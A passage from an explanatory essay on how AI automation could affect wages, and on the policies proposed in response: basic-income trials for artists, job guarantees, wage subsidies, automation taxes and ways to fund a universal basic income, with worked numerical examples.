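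Earnings from both kinds of work fell, according to the paper. In a later article for a general audience, the evaluators wrote more cautiously that the programme did not change artists' overall income, and that incomes varied too much to isolate an effect on total earnings (reprinted in AM 920 The Answer's *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month*). Neither account of the New York programme supports the Irish finding that artists earned more from art once they had a grant. The New York grant was smaller and ended sooner, so artists had less time to turn extra hours into sales.

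The New York evidence is also weaker than the Irish evidence because only 23% of unsuccessful applicants answered the main survey, compared with 56% of recipients. Noonan and Woronkowicz gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom replied. This corrects for differences in age, location or art form, but not for anything the application form didn't ask about, such as how well an artist's career was going that year. Creatives Rebuild New York also paid for the evaluation, as Woronkowicz and Noonan disclose in *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month*.

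### Deciding who is an artist

Each of these programmes had to define who counted as an artist. The Irish pilot asked for two pieces of evidence, such as membership of an arts body, income from art or a press review. Two rejected grant applications also counted as proof of active engagement. New York accepted people who made art to express themselves, preserve a tradition or serve a community. It excluded wedding photography and cooking, and did not judge quality. Fewer than 8% of applicants failed the check, and organisers found one small fraud ring, which had submitted five applications with the same fake identity documents.

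*Who Are Artists* (2024), by Woronkowicz, Noonan and Malone, compares the New York applicants with federal data and finds that the federal data miss a substantial part of the artistic workforce. Surveys that sort people by their main job would count a painter who works 30 hours a week in a café as a café worker. *Basic Income for Artists Programs*, a journal article from the same research, finds that federal data especially underrepresent artists from marginalised communities and those in less commercial art forms, who are often the people such programmes are meant to reach.

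A program can afford a loose definition of an artist when a lottery caps the number of recipients. The BKR had no cap, so each additional person who met its definition raised its cost. Far more people would try to meet any definition if most had lost their wages and artists could claim an income that others could not. Someone who had never painted would have good reason to start, or at least to collect evidence of being an artist, such as two rejection letters. A payment to everyone would avoid the problem, since officials would no longer need to decide who is an artist.

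The trials are weak evidence of what other people would do with such a payment. Every participant had applied as an artist, and most had already organised their lives around making art despite the low pay. A grant let them do more of it. Trials on the general population are a better guide to whether a warehouse worker or an accountant who lost a job to a machine would take up music.

The recipients also lived among people who still had jobs. Those people's wages paid for most of the tickets, commissions and lessons that brought in the recipients' art income, and taxes on those wages helped to fund the grants. Because the schemes were small, an artist with more time could find an audience among people who were not making art themselves. Rushton notes that the New York recipients were more likely to win other grants and prizes, an advantage that would vanish if every artist had the same income,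 because the number of prizes is fixed. Audiences' time is also limited, so if millions of people used a guaranteed income to make more art, many would probably have to be content with making it for a few friends.

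## The case for keeping paid work

Defenders of paid work want to protect wages rather than replace them, and even the artists' schemes relied partly on other people's wages. Workers produce something that other people use, and they can bargain because employers need the work done. People who live on grants cannot bargain this way because they have no work to withhold.

Defenders of paid work also deny that mass unemployment is inevitable. Gene Sperling argues in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* that people can still decide where technology leads. If so, a government that plans for a world without jobs may help bring it about.

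### A job for anyone who asks

Pavlina Tcherneva's *The Job Guarantee* (2018) sets out a detailed plan for the United States. An unemployed person goes to a local job centre, which keeps a list of approved projects. A town or nonprofit hires the person, and the federal government pays $15 an hour plus benefits worth another 20%. A full-time job pays $31,200 a year and costs $37,440 with benefits, before materials and administration. The work includes insulating homes, clearing vacant lots and helping in schools. In one example, a collective employs painters, actors and musicians to put on shows and teach free classes, so a job guarantee could also serve as patronage, much as the Federal Art Project did.

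A job guarantee would also raise pay for people who never use it. A driver on $11 an hour could leave for a guaranteed job at $15, so private employers would have to match the public offer. The programme would grow in recessions and shrink as firms started hiring again. Tcherneva expected it to employ 11 to 16 million Americans at first, at a net cost of 0.8% to 2% of GDP. Newer estimates in a presentation by Tcherneva (2026) show an average cost of 0.8% to 1.5% of GDP and a gain of 1.2 to 2.5 million private jobs. These estimates come from an institute that has long promoted the job guarantee, and they apply to an economy in which private firms still want workers.

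After its 2001 economic crisis, Argentina offered one unemployed head of each household four hours of work a day at the minimum wage. The scheme was running within six months and employed two million people, or 13% of the labour force. *After the Wreckage* (Tcherneva, 2026) reports that the government later moved women back towards cash benefits, although the women preferred the jobs. Tcherneva now wants a permanent programme that staffs clinics, nursing homes and childcare centres, and has dropped the earlier aim of keeping it as small as possible. A basic income gives parents money for childcare, but it doesn't ensure there is a nursery nearby. Tom Steyer's 2026 campaign in California made a narrower promise of well-paid jobs with benefits for workers affected by AI.

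### Topping up low wages

A wage subsidy leaves hiring to private employers. In *Rewarding Work* (2007), the economist Edmund Phelps proposes paying firms for every low-wage worker they employ, with the largest payments for the lowest paid. If a worker's output is worth $8 an hour and the state adds $3, a firm can pay up to $11 without losing money. Competition for workers should then push pay towards $11.

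If workers are plentiful, firms may keep part of the $3 subsidy. Widerquist (2008), in *Problems with Wage Subsidies*, objects that Phelps uses one theory of prices to show that workers would receive the whole subsidy and an opposing theory to argue against unions and public jobs. Phelps's original 1997 plan would have cost $185 billion a year, according to the Manhattan Institute. Phelps (2020), in *Poverty as Injustice*, opposes UBI, arguing that it would draw people away from work and that the same money could raise low wages enough for people to support themselves.

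Glasner and Ozimek (2025), in *How to end low-wage work forever*, would pay the worker directly. The state covers 80% of the gap between the employer's wage and a target of $16, which is itself 80% of the median hourly wage. If the employer pays *w*, the worker gets

$$w + 0.8(16 - w) = 12.80 + 0.2w$$

Someone on $8 an hour ends up with $14.40, and someone on $12 with $15.20. Glasner and Ozimek chose 80% rather than 100% so that workers would still gain from a raise, but they keep only 20 cents of each extra dollar. An employer could also cut pay by a dollar, and the worker would lose just 20 cents.

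Employers must pay at least $7.25 themselves. Without this floor, a restaurant could pretend to employ someone at no wage, and the two could split the $12.80 subsidy. Such fraud becomes profitable when the subsidy exceeds the wage, which happens at wages below about $7.11.

### Shorter weeks and fewer layoffs

Another way to preserve jobs is to share out the hours. Suppose someone earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week. Cutting the week to 32 hours at the same pay raises the hourly cost from $25 to $31.25. If AI tools let the worker do 25% more per hour, the employer gets the same output for the same money and the worker gains a day off. If they don't, labour becomes more expensive and the employer has more reason to automate.

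A job guarantee could shorten working hours at private firms without a law requiring it. Tcherneva suggests that if guaranteed jobs offered full pay for 30 or 35 hours, other employers would have to compete with those terms. France used a law to cut its standard week from 39 to 35 hours around 2000, and economists still disagree about whether this created jobs.

Wage insurance helps people who have to take a lower-paying job. If an accountant's pay falls from $80,000 to $50,000 a year, insurance that covers half the gap pays $15,000 a year for a limited time. This makes the new job easier to accept but doesn't help someone who can't find one. A retention credit is a tax reduction for employers who avoid layoffs. It also rewards them for keeping people they would have kept anyway. If a $5,000 credit for each of 100 workers saves ten jobs, each saved job costs $50,000. Amodei would accept such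 inefficiencies to slow job loss and gain time, expecting AI's productivity gains to make up for them.

### Steering the technology

The economist Daron Acemoglu wants to change which machines companies build. He and Pascual Restrepo distinguish between technology that takes over people's tasks and technology that creates new tasks for them. An AI system that helps electricians diagnose unfamiliar faults lets them take on harder jobs. A chatbot that is slightly cheaper than a call-centre worker, and no better, eliminates a job for very little gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

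Taxes can encourage firms to replace workers with machines even when the machines use more resources. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, a task that costs $100 with a person or $110 with a machine before tax would cost $125 with the person and $115.50 with the machine after tax, so the firm would choose the machine. Equal tax rates would remove that incentive, and governments could direct public research money towards tools that help workers.

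Acemoglu argued in a 2019 column, *Why Universal Basic Income Is a Bad Idea*, that UBI would cost too much and resembled the bread and circuses that Roman rulers used to pacify the public. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson add that adopting UBI means accepting a future in which a talented few support everyone else. This is a good argument against giving up on jobs too early, but it assumes that tools that help workers can be told apart from tools that harm them. If software lets one accountant do the work of five, the other four keep their jobs only if customers want five times as much accounting. If AI did every task better than people, there would be few workers left for tools to help.

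### The AI layoff trap

Companies might automate too much even by their own standards, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They model a group of identical firms that compete in one industry and choose how many tasks to automate. Their illustrative values work out as follows if a worker earns $100 a day:

1. AI can do the worker's task for $30, so automating it saves $70.
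2. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others. The extra cost of integrating AI rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest.
3. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage from a new job or benefits, and so loses $70.
4. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales.
5. With seven firms in the industry, the firm that automated the task bears only $5 of that loss.

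Each firm therefore gains $65 from automating a task, before integration costs, and stops when integration costs $65. It automates 65% of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the full $35 loss and stop at 35%. In symbols, let *s* be the saving per task, *ℓ* the lost sales, *N* the number of firms and *k* the integration cost of the hardest task. Then

$$\text{share automated} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k} \qquad \text{best for all firms} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

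A firm gains by automating 65% whatever its rivals do, so an agreement to hold back would not last. At 65%, the average worker's income falls from $100 to $54.50, and the firms' profit per task is $1.63 higher than with no automation. If the firms had all stopped at 35%, workers and firms would both be better off, with income at $75.50 and profit per task $6.13 higher than with no automation. A monopolist stops at 35% because it bears all of the lost demand. With more competitors, each firm bears less of that loss and automates more.

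A UBI raises every firm's sales by the same amount, however much the firm automates. Automating the next task still saves the firm $70 and costs it $5 in sales, so it still automates 65% of tasks. Under a 30% tax on profits, the owner keeps 70 cents of each dollar, so the choice that makes the most profit before tax also makes the most after tax. A charge of $30 per automated task changes the decision because it cuts the saving to $40, or $35 after the lost sales, and the firm stops at 35%.

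| Policy | Share each firm automates | Share that is best for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| UBI | 65% | 35% |
| 30% tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Replacing 60% of lost wages instead of 30% | 67% | 50% |
| $30 charge per automated task | 35% | 35% |
| $30 credit per task that a person still does | 35% | 35% |

Wage insurance slightly increases automation but reduces the harm, because displaced workers keep spending. The retention credit in the last row has the same effect on a firm's choice as the charge, but it costs the government money.

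Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's result for profit taxes is slightly oversimplified. They treat the redistributed tax revenue as a fixed sum, although it would depend on firms' profits. If the government gives the revenue to workers, the tax works like profit-sharing, which they find narrows the gap. Correcting this makes little difference here, since with a 30% tax, firms would automate about 64% instead of 65%.

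### What the trap depends on

The trap requires at least two competing firms, displaced workers who lose income, and owners whose profits partly leave the industry. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand and firms would automate too little. In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If they spent half their profits on them, firms would automate 61%, still far above 35%. The gap remains when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let wages fall and new firms enter.

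Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that automation is wasteful depends on how they measure waste. In their basic model, firms always make the same quantity of goods, and when workers spend less, prices fall until everything sells. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count the lost wages and profits but not the buyers' gain from lower prices. Firms would earn more if they all automated less, but a cartel would also earn more by keeping prices high, so higher profits alone don't show that automation is wasteful.

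They also consider AI that produces more per task than a person. Even if it produced ten times as much, the best rate for all firms in this example would still be 35%, because prices would fall as output rose, leaving total revenue unchanged. They acknowledge that counting money in this way understates what people gain from having more goods. The model therefore gives good reason to expect competing firms to ignore some of the harm from layoffs, but it is a poor guide to how much automation a society should want.

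### When the work is worth very little

Slowing automation can mean giving up output or free time that people could share. If an AI could do a worker's $100 day of work for $30, the firm could use the AI and pay the worker $70 to stay at home, at no extra cost. The worker would give up $30 for a free day, or just $1 if the AI cost $1. Defenders of paid work can reply that nobody has promised to pay the $70, whereas the worker already has the wage.

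Wage subsidies become harder to run as AI gets cheaper. If AI does an hour's work for $12, keeping a person in that job at $15 takes a subsidy of about $3. If AI does it for $2, the subsidy has to be $13. Glasner and Ozimek say that Congress could widen the range of wages that qualify, but their formula ties the target wage to the median wage, so the range would shrink as wages fell. If the median fell from $20 to $10, the target would fall from $16 to $8, and someone earning $8 would no longer get any subsidy. Their $7.25 floor would also exclude workers whose output was worth less than that, while a lower floor would encourage fake jobs. Hoon and Phelps fund the subsidy with a payroll tax in *Low-wage employment subsidies in a labor-turnover model of the “natural rate”*, but that tax would raise less as wages fell.

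A job guarantee doesn't need private employers, but critics say it would waste people's time on made-up jobs. Tcherneva replies that there is plenty of useful work that no company finds profitable, such as caring for old people who can't pay. Her reply is convincing today, but it would be less convincing if machines could do this work too, because many jobs would then exist only because the state kept machines out of them. The plan also isn't designed for the engineers and accountants whom AI may displace, who could join only at the base wage of $15 an hour.

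As the value of the work falls, a job guarantee starts to look like a UBI with compulsory attendance. Tcherneva's programme is voluntary, but people with no other income would have to attend to get paid. Her budget gives a rough idea of when attendance stops being worthwhile. An hour of guaranteed work costs $18 in pay and benefits, plus another 25% ($4.50) for materials and administration. The state would do better to pay the $18 and let the worker stay at home if the hour is worth less than $4.50, counting its benefit to other people and any satisfaction the worker gets from it, minus the value of the worker's free time. It could also keep the projects open without docking pay for absence, so that people who found the work worthwhile could still come.

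## Will automation end the wage as most people's main income?

An hour of human work will become nearly worthless only if machines can do everything, or nearly everything, that people do. If machines can do most things but not nearly all, the average worker could earn more than today.

### Three cases in one small town

Growiec and colleagues distinguish three cases. AI may remain a tool that people use. It may do some essential tasks by itself while others still need a person. Or it may do every essential task, which would make it transformative.

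A hypothetical town of 100 workers produces only home-care visits. Each visit takes an hour of planning and an hour of care, so the workers can provide 50 visits an hour. The town then acquires 900 machines.

If the machines are only tools, they might cut the work in a visit from 2 hours to 1.6, so the town would get 62.5 visits an hour. An extra machine is useless without an extra worker, so the owners compete to rent out their machines and can charge very little.

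If the machines can do all the planning, the planners become carers and the town gets 100 visits an hour. Planning these visits takes only 100 of the 900 machines, so it costs almost nothing. Each worker earns enough in an hour to buy nearly one visit, twice as much as before.

Now suppose the same machines can also provide care. People and machines together supply 1,000 hours, enough for 500 visits. Each hour adds half a visit, whether a person or a machine does the work, so the 100 workers, who supply 100 of those hours, earn wages worth 50 visits in total.

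| | Visits per hour | Workers' share | Pay for an hour's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 100% | 0.5 visits |
| AI as a tool | 62.5 | Nearly 100% | About 0.6 visits |
| AI does the planning | 100 | Nearly 100% | About 1 visit |
| AI does everything, 900 machines | 500 | 10% | 0.5 visits |
| AI does everything, 9,900 machines | 5,000 | 1% | 0.5 visits |

Workers keep a large share of income as long as production needs them, because adding machines makes their time scarcer. Once machines can do the whole job, the town can expand without people, and the workers' share shrinks with every machine it adds. Real economies also pay for buildings and equipment. In Growiec and colleagues' model, a stable share of income goes to buildings and equipment in the first two cases, and eventually nearly all of it does in the third.

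The example assumes that companies compete to supply the planning machines. A company that owned all of them could charge up to 50 of the 100 visits, since the workers would earn only 50 without them. This is a concern because Growiec and colleagues expect AI to favour a few dominant firms. The example also assumes that planners can become carers immediately. Planners who cannot must compete with a machine that costs almost nothing. Even if labour as a whole keeps its share, many people could lose most of their income.

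### Falling shares and falling wages

In the town, workers earn half a visit an hour both before AI and after full automation, although their share falls from 100% to 1%. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for a whole economy. Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Output then approaches

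$$Y = A(Q + C)$$

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power, *C* is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output per unit of computing power. Labour's share is at most *C*/(*Q* + *C*), which falls towards zero as *Q* grows. Wages don't fall to zero, because a worker still saves the computing power that a replacement would use.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If a group of workers could produce more in a zone without AI, the economy would gain by letting them do so, so in a competitive economy they must already earn at least what they could produce there.

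This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Restrepo compares wages after AGI with those in an economy without computing power, whereas today's workers already benefit from computers. In the town, pay doubles when machines take over the planning, then halves when they learn to provide care. It ends no lower than it began, but a carer who had been earning the equivalent of one visit an hour would lose half of that. The result also concerns total wages, so some workers can lose while others gain.

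The argument also fails if people and machines compete for another scarce resource. Suppose each visit needs a vehicle and the town has only 400. Once machines can provide care, the town has 1,000 hours of work available, but 400 visits need only 800. An extra worker adds nothing, so pay falls towards zero and the vehicle owners collect the income until someone builds more vehicles. A zone without AI would not protect its residents if they could not afford vehicles. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy.

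Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more pessimistic about wages. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can fall even earlier if automation frees workers faster than the economy accumulates the capital to employ them. Restrepo agrees that pay drops when automation reaches the last task a worker can do. The two models' conclusions differ mostly because they compare wages with different starting points.

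Workers might keep their jobs for some time after AI could do them in principle, because computing power is limited. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10<sup>21</sup> calculations per second for all the world's computers and 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> for one human brain. By these estimates, matching eight billion brains would take 80,000 to 8 million times today's computing power. Computing power has grown about a thousandfold in 18 years, and at that pace it would reach this level in roughly 30 to 40 years. If it doubled every six months, as the computing power devoted to frontier AI has, it would get there in 8 to 12 years. These figures are very rough, and AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

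If computing power is the constraint, Restrepo expects a gradual transition with rising total wages. If algorithms are the constraint and computing power is plentiful, a breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole occupation almost at once.

### The last few tasks

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold up the rest "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy:

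$$\frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity *σ* at 0.3, which means that doing more of one task does not easily make up for doing less of another. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so at this elasticity infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise it by just under a fifth.

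The second figure is probably too low because it leaves out anything the displaced workers would add to the remaining tasks, as if the planners in the town had gone home instead of becoming carers. It also depends heavily on *σ*. If *σ* were 0.75, output would more than triple.

Jones and Tonetti's long-run results are even more extreme than the town's. If 3% of tasks always need a person, machines eventually become so abundant that capital's share of income falls to zero and nearly all income goes to labour. If machines can do every task, capital's share rises to 100%. If the tasks that need a person dwindle but never quite disappear, capital's share settles at around 37%. When they assume automation continues at its historical pace, growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. A country could therefore be heading towards an economy without wages while its growth figures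 show little sign of it.

Their timing is much less certain. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. From this they infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation twofold, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also simulate an economy that automates as fast as the computer industry has. If machines can eventually do every task, income in the simulation becomes infinite before 2060, which is impossible but shows how much the assumed pace matters. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers faster growth distinctly possible, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

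Trammell and Patel agree with Jones about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that, at least in the United States, capital has not easily replaced labour. They also accept that labour's share of income could rise if people remain a bottleneck. But they think robots and AI will eventually remove the bottleneck, after which capital's share will approach 100%. The estimates in the review cannot settle whether that will happen, because they all come from economies in which machines needed people.

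Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a lasting weak link. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to account for physical tasks often being harder for machines than intellectual ones. If physical work stays expensive enough to automate, labour can keep a positive share of income even with unlimited computing power. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These tasks are difficult, but difficulty alone would not protect wages permanently.

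A milder argument for optimism is that machines can do a great deal of work and still account for little of the economy's income. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that households spend far more on housing, transport and restaurant meals than on computers and software, because computing has become so cheap. Farm machinery also replaced most jobs in the economy without impoverishing workers. This argument holds only while people have other valuable things to do.

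Some people appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. On this view, people would specialise in the work where machines' advantage is smallest. Restrepo replies that this fails when one side keeps growing. If a town had 100 carers and used machines only to plan their visits, the machines would soon plan more visits than the carers could make. The town would then do better to use some of the machines as carers.

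### Work that people want from people

Customers may also want a person to do some work even when a machine could do it as well. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. Live music, sport, hospitality and some art could be other examples.

If machines alone make everything except the services people provide to one another, labour's share of income equals the share of all spending, including investment, that goes to those services. Suppose workers now receive $50 of every $100 of income. Automation then raises total income tenfold, to $1,000. People invest $600 in more machines and spend a quarter of the remaining $400 on services from other people. Workers receive $100, twice as much as before, although their share has fallen from 50% to 10%. If total income had only doubled, a 10% share would give them $20, and they would be much poorer.

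People's preference for human service can support wages even if labour's share of income falls, provided the economy grows enough. But Trammell and Patel expect the people who save most to end up with most of the wealth, and money they reinvest in robots is not spent on human service.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable, and thinks few people would insist on a human therapist if a machine could know them perfectly, be available at any hour and match the skill of the best therapists in the world. On this view, enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human, so human therapists can charge no more than that computing power costs. People could still do such work, since the economy can grow without more of it, but their wages would not keep up with growth.

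This seems right for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better. It is less convincing for a football match or a friend's wedding, where replacing the people with better machines would create a different product. No one knows how much of their income people in a very rich society would spend on such things. In experiments with computer games and short stories, buyers paid little or nothing extra for human work. Those results are discouraging, but the experiments involved strangers and small sums.

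### What the figures for 2026 can show

According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a November speech that US workers' share of income had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and begun to fall in 2001, long before current AI. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The latest figure, 52.8%, is therefore not yet a dramatic break.

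The broader measure's fall to 49.6% does not necessarily mean that workers earn less. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) notes that profits have grown much faster than pay. Neither measure can show why labour's share is falling. Market power, weak unions and higher rents could all reduce it without automation.

Labour's share of income falls when output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. If productivity rises by 2.1% and real pay by 1%, workers earn more, but their share shrinks by about 1.1%. US productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, so real hourly wages fell by about 0.7%.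 One year of high inflation could explain this fall.

Productivity is a useful check on claims of mass replacement. If machines took over a tenth of all working hours and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 11%. Productivity growth is 2.1%, near the bottom of its range over the past two years, so nothing on that scale has happened yet.

Unemployment was just 4.0% in November, but that figure excludes jobless people who aren't looking for work. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Some of these people may have given up after losing a job to AI, but retirement and lower immigration would also shrink the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Manufacturing added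 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI, so for now AI is also creating physical work.

Average employment figures can hide job losses among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% after late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. They compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies is a less likely explanation. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Danish records up to 2024. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks.

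Challenger, Gray & Christmas's count of 87,000 job cuts attributed to AI seems more direct but relies on employers' stated reasons. Some employers may blame AI to please investors rather than admit to weak sales, while others may not mention it for fear of bad publicity. The count also misses jobs that employers never advertised because AI could do the work. US employers normally lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month, so 87,000 over five months is about 1% of the total.

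Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in employment or productivity data, and that findings about one generation of models can quickly go out of date. The 2026 figures are good evidence that AI has not yet replaced wages, but they are of limited use for predicting the 2030s.

### When full automation might come

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The "patient" expect a gradual change over several decades or longer. The "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it destroys.

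Individual forecasts made in late 2026 vary too. In November, Patel, who had expected a much longer wait earlier in the year, predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Full automation would also require capable robots and enough hardware to run them all. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published the same month.

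An older survey gives much later dates. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2116, but by 2047 when the question was about every task rather than every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Both dates also look late given how fast AI has progressed since then.

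If Erdil's median is right, someone who starts work at 25 today has an even chance of seeing full automation by age 39, with 26 years left before retiring at 65.

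## Where would the money come from?

Paying $12,000 a year to everyone in the United States would cost $4.1 trillion, or about 13% of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion. Paying only the 267 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion, or 10%. American taxes come to about 25% of GDP (Korinek and Lockwood, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, 2026), so a payment to everyone would cost about half as much as Americans now pay in taxes.

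### Gross and net cost

These gross figures overstate how much money would change hands. Suppose five adults earn nothing, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000, and each receives the $12,000 grant and pays the 30% income tax from the earlier example. The state pays out $60,000 and collects $60,000. The two poorest adults gain a total of $18,000, the middle one breaks even, and the two richest lose a total of $18,000. The net cost is therefore $18,000, or 30% of the gross cost.

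Karl Widerquist made a similar calculation for the whole United States in 2017, with $12,000 for each adult, $6,000 for each child and a 50% tax on other income. The gross cost was $3.4 trillion, but the net cost was $539 billion, about 3% of GDP. The net cost is low partly because the tax rate is high. A single adult who earns $24,000 pays $12,000 in tax, which cancels out the grant. But that adult keeps only half of any pay rise, so a UBI with a small net cost can still discourage work.

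In Britain, people can earn £12,570 a year before they pay income tax at 20% or national insurance at 8%. These two exemptions save most full-time employees about £3,520 a year. A government could abolish both and instead pay every adult £3,520 a year (£68 a week). For 55 million adults, the gross cost would be £194 billion, about 6% of GDP. Yet an employee on £25,000 would have the same income as before. The net cost comes mainly from adults who earn too little to use the exemptions in full, and from pensioners, who don't pay national insurance. But £68 a week is less than a third of the full state pension, so a grant that people could live on would cost much more.

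Cancelling other benefits would save some money. But the average retired American worker gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security and would lose half of that if a grant of $1,000 a month replaced it.

Korinek and Lockwood's figures also allow a rough estimate of the tax rates needed. Personal income is about 80% of US GDP and consumption about two-thirds. Raising another 11% of GDP would require adding about 14 percentage points to a flat tax on all personal income, or 16.5 points to a tax on all consumption, assuming people did not earn or spend less as a result.

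### Whether equal payments reduce inequality

A UBI alone reduces inequality relative to the average income. Growiec and colleagues write that it is neutral for inequality because adding the same sum to every income leaves the variance unchanged, but this is true only of the variance in dollars. If two people with incomes of 10 and 90 each receive another 50, they end up with 60 and 140. The gap between them is still 80, but the average income has doubled, so the Gini coefficient halves from 0.4 to 0.2. Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Gini would change slightly, which understates the change in this example. Their own measure of inequality, which divides each income by the average before taking the variance, falls from 0.64 to 0.16.

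How a basic income is funded affects how much it reduces inequality. Suppose two people with incomes of 10 and 90 have to pay for the grant themselves. A 50% tax on both incomes would fund a grant of 25 each and leave them with 30 and 70, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.4 to 0.2. A fixed charge of 25 each would fund the same grant but leave their incomes at 10 and 90.

### Wages and spending

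The table lists ten things a government could tax.

| What the state taxes | Who mostly bears it | Main ways to avoid it | What happens as automation spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Workers | Working less; taking pay as business profit | Shrinks as a share of income |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, including retired savers | Cash sales; shopping abroad | Holds up while owners spend their income |
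| Company profits | Shareholders, and partly workers and customers | Booking profits in low-tax countries | Probably grows |
| Investment income | Savers and investors | Delaying the sale of assets; emigrating | Grows |
| Wealth | Rich households | Undervaluing assets; emigrating | Grows |
| Land | Current landowners | Very few | May grow slowly |
| Robots | Their owners and customers | Calling the machine something else | Grows |
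| Computing power | Data centre owners and AI users | Building data centres abroad | Grows |
| Tokens | AI users and companies | Foreign providers; changing what counts as a token | May grow, then fade |
| Energy | Data centres and their customers | Moving; using more efficient chips | Grows unless efficiency improves faster |

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise. Let *L* be labour's share of income and *ε* the response of working hours to take-home pay. Then

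$$\frac{\text{maximum revenue}}{\text{output}} = \frac{L}{1+\varepsilon L}$$

If *ε* is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5%. A wage tax can then raise up to 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but only 9.5% when labour's share is 10%, and that requires a tax rate of 95%. Below a labour share of about 12%, no wage tax could pay for a grant that costs 11% of GDP. The tax might still raise more dollars than it does now if the economy had grown enough, but the grant would have to shrink relative to other incomes.

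Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax consumption, a tax that would still fall on existing wealth as wages disappear. A 25% sales tax works like a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth, because $100 buys goods with a pre-tax price of $80, whether it comes from wages or savings.

A constant sales tax also leaves the reward for saving intact. At 5% a year, $100 doubles in about 14 years. With the sales tax, a saver can buy $80 worth of goods today or $160 worth later, so waiting still doubles what the money buys. A 40% tax on investment income would cut the return to 3%, and the $100 would grow to only $151 in that time. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, replacing such a tax with a higher consumption tax can make everyone better off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes. Growiec and colleagues prefer taxes on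 capital because those reduce inequality more, but don't calculate how much investment those taxes would prevent.

Sales taxes usually take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend nearly everything they have. But if the government pays out the revenue equally, poor households get back more than they paid, because rich households pay many more dollars of tax.

The harder problem is owners who spend very little. If everyone else lives on the grant, the tax on their shopping merely comes back to them in the next grant. Let *C* be the goods the owners buy, *G* the goods everyone else buys and *t* the tax rate. Recipients spend their grants in full and all the revenue goes into grants, so

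$$(1+t)G = t(C+G), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad G = tC$$

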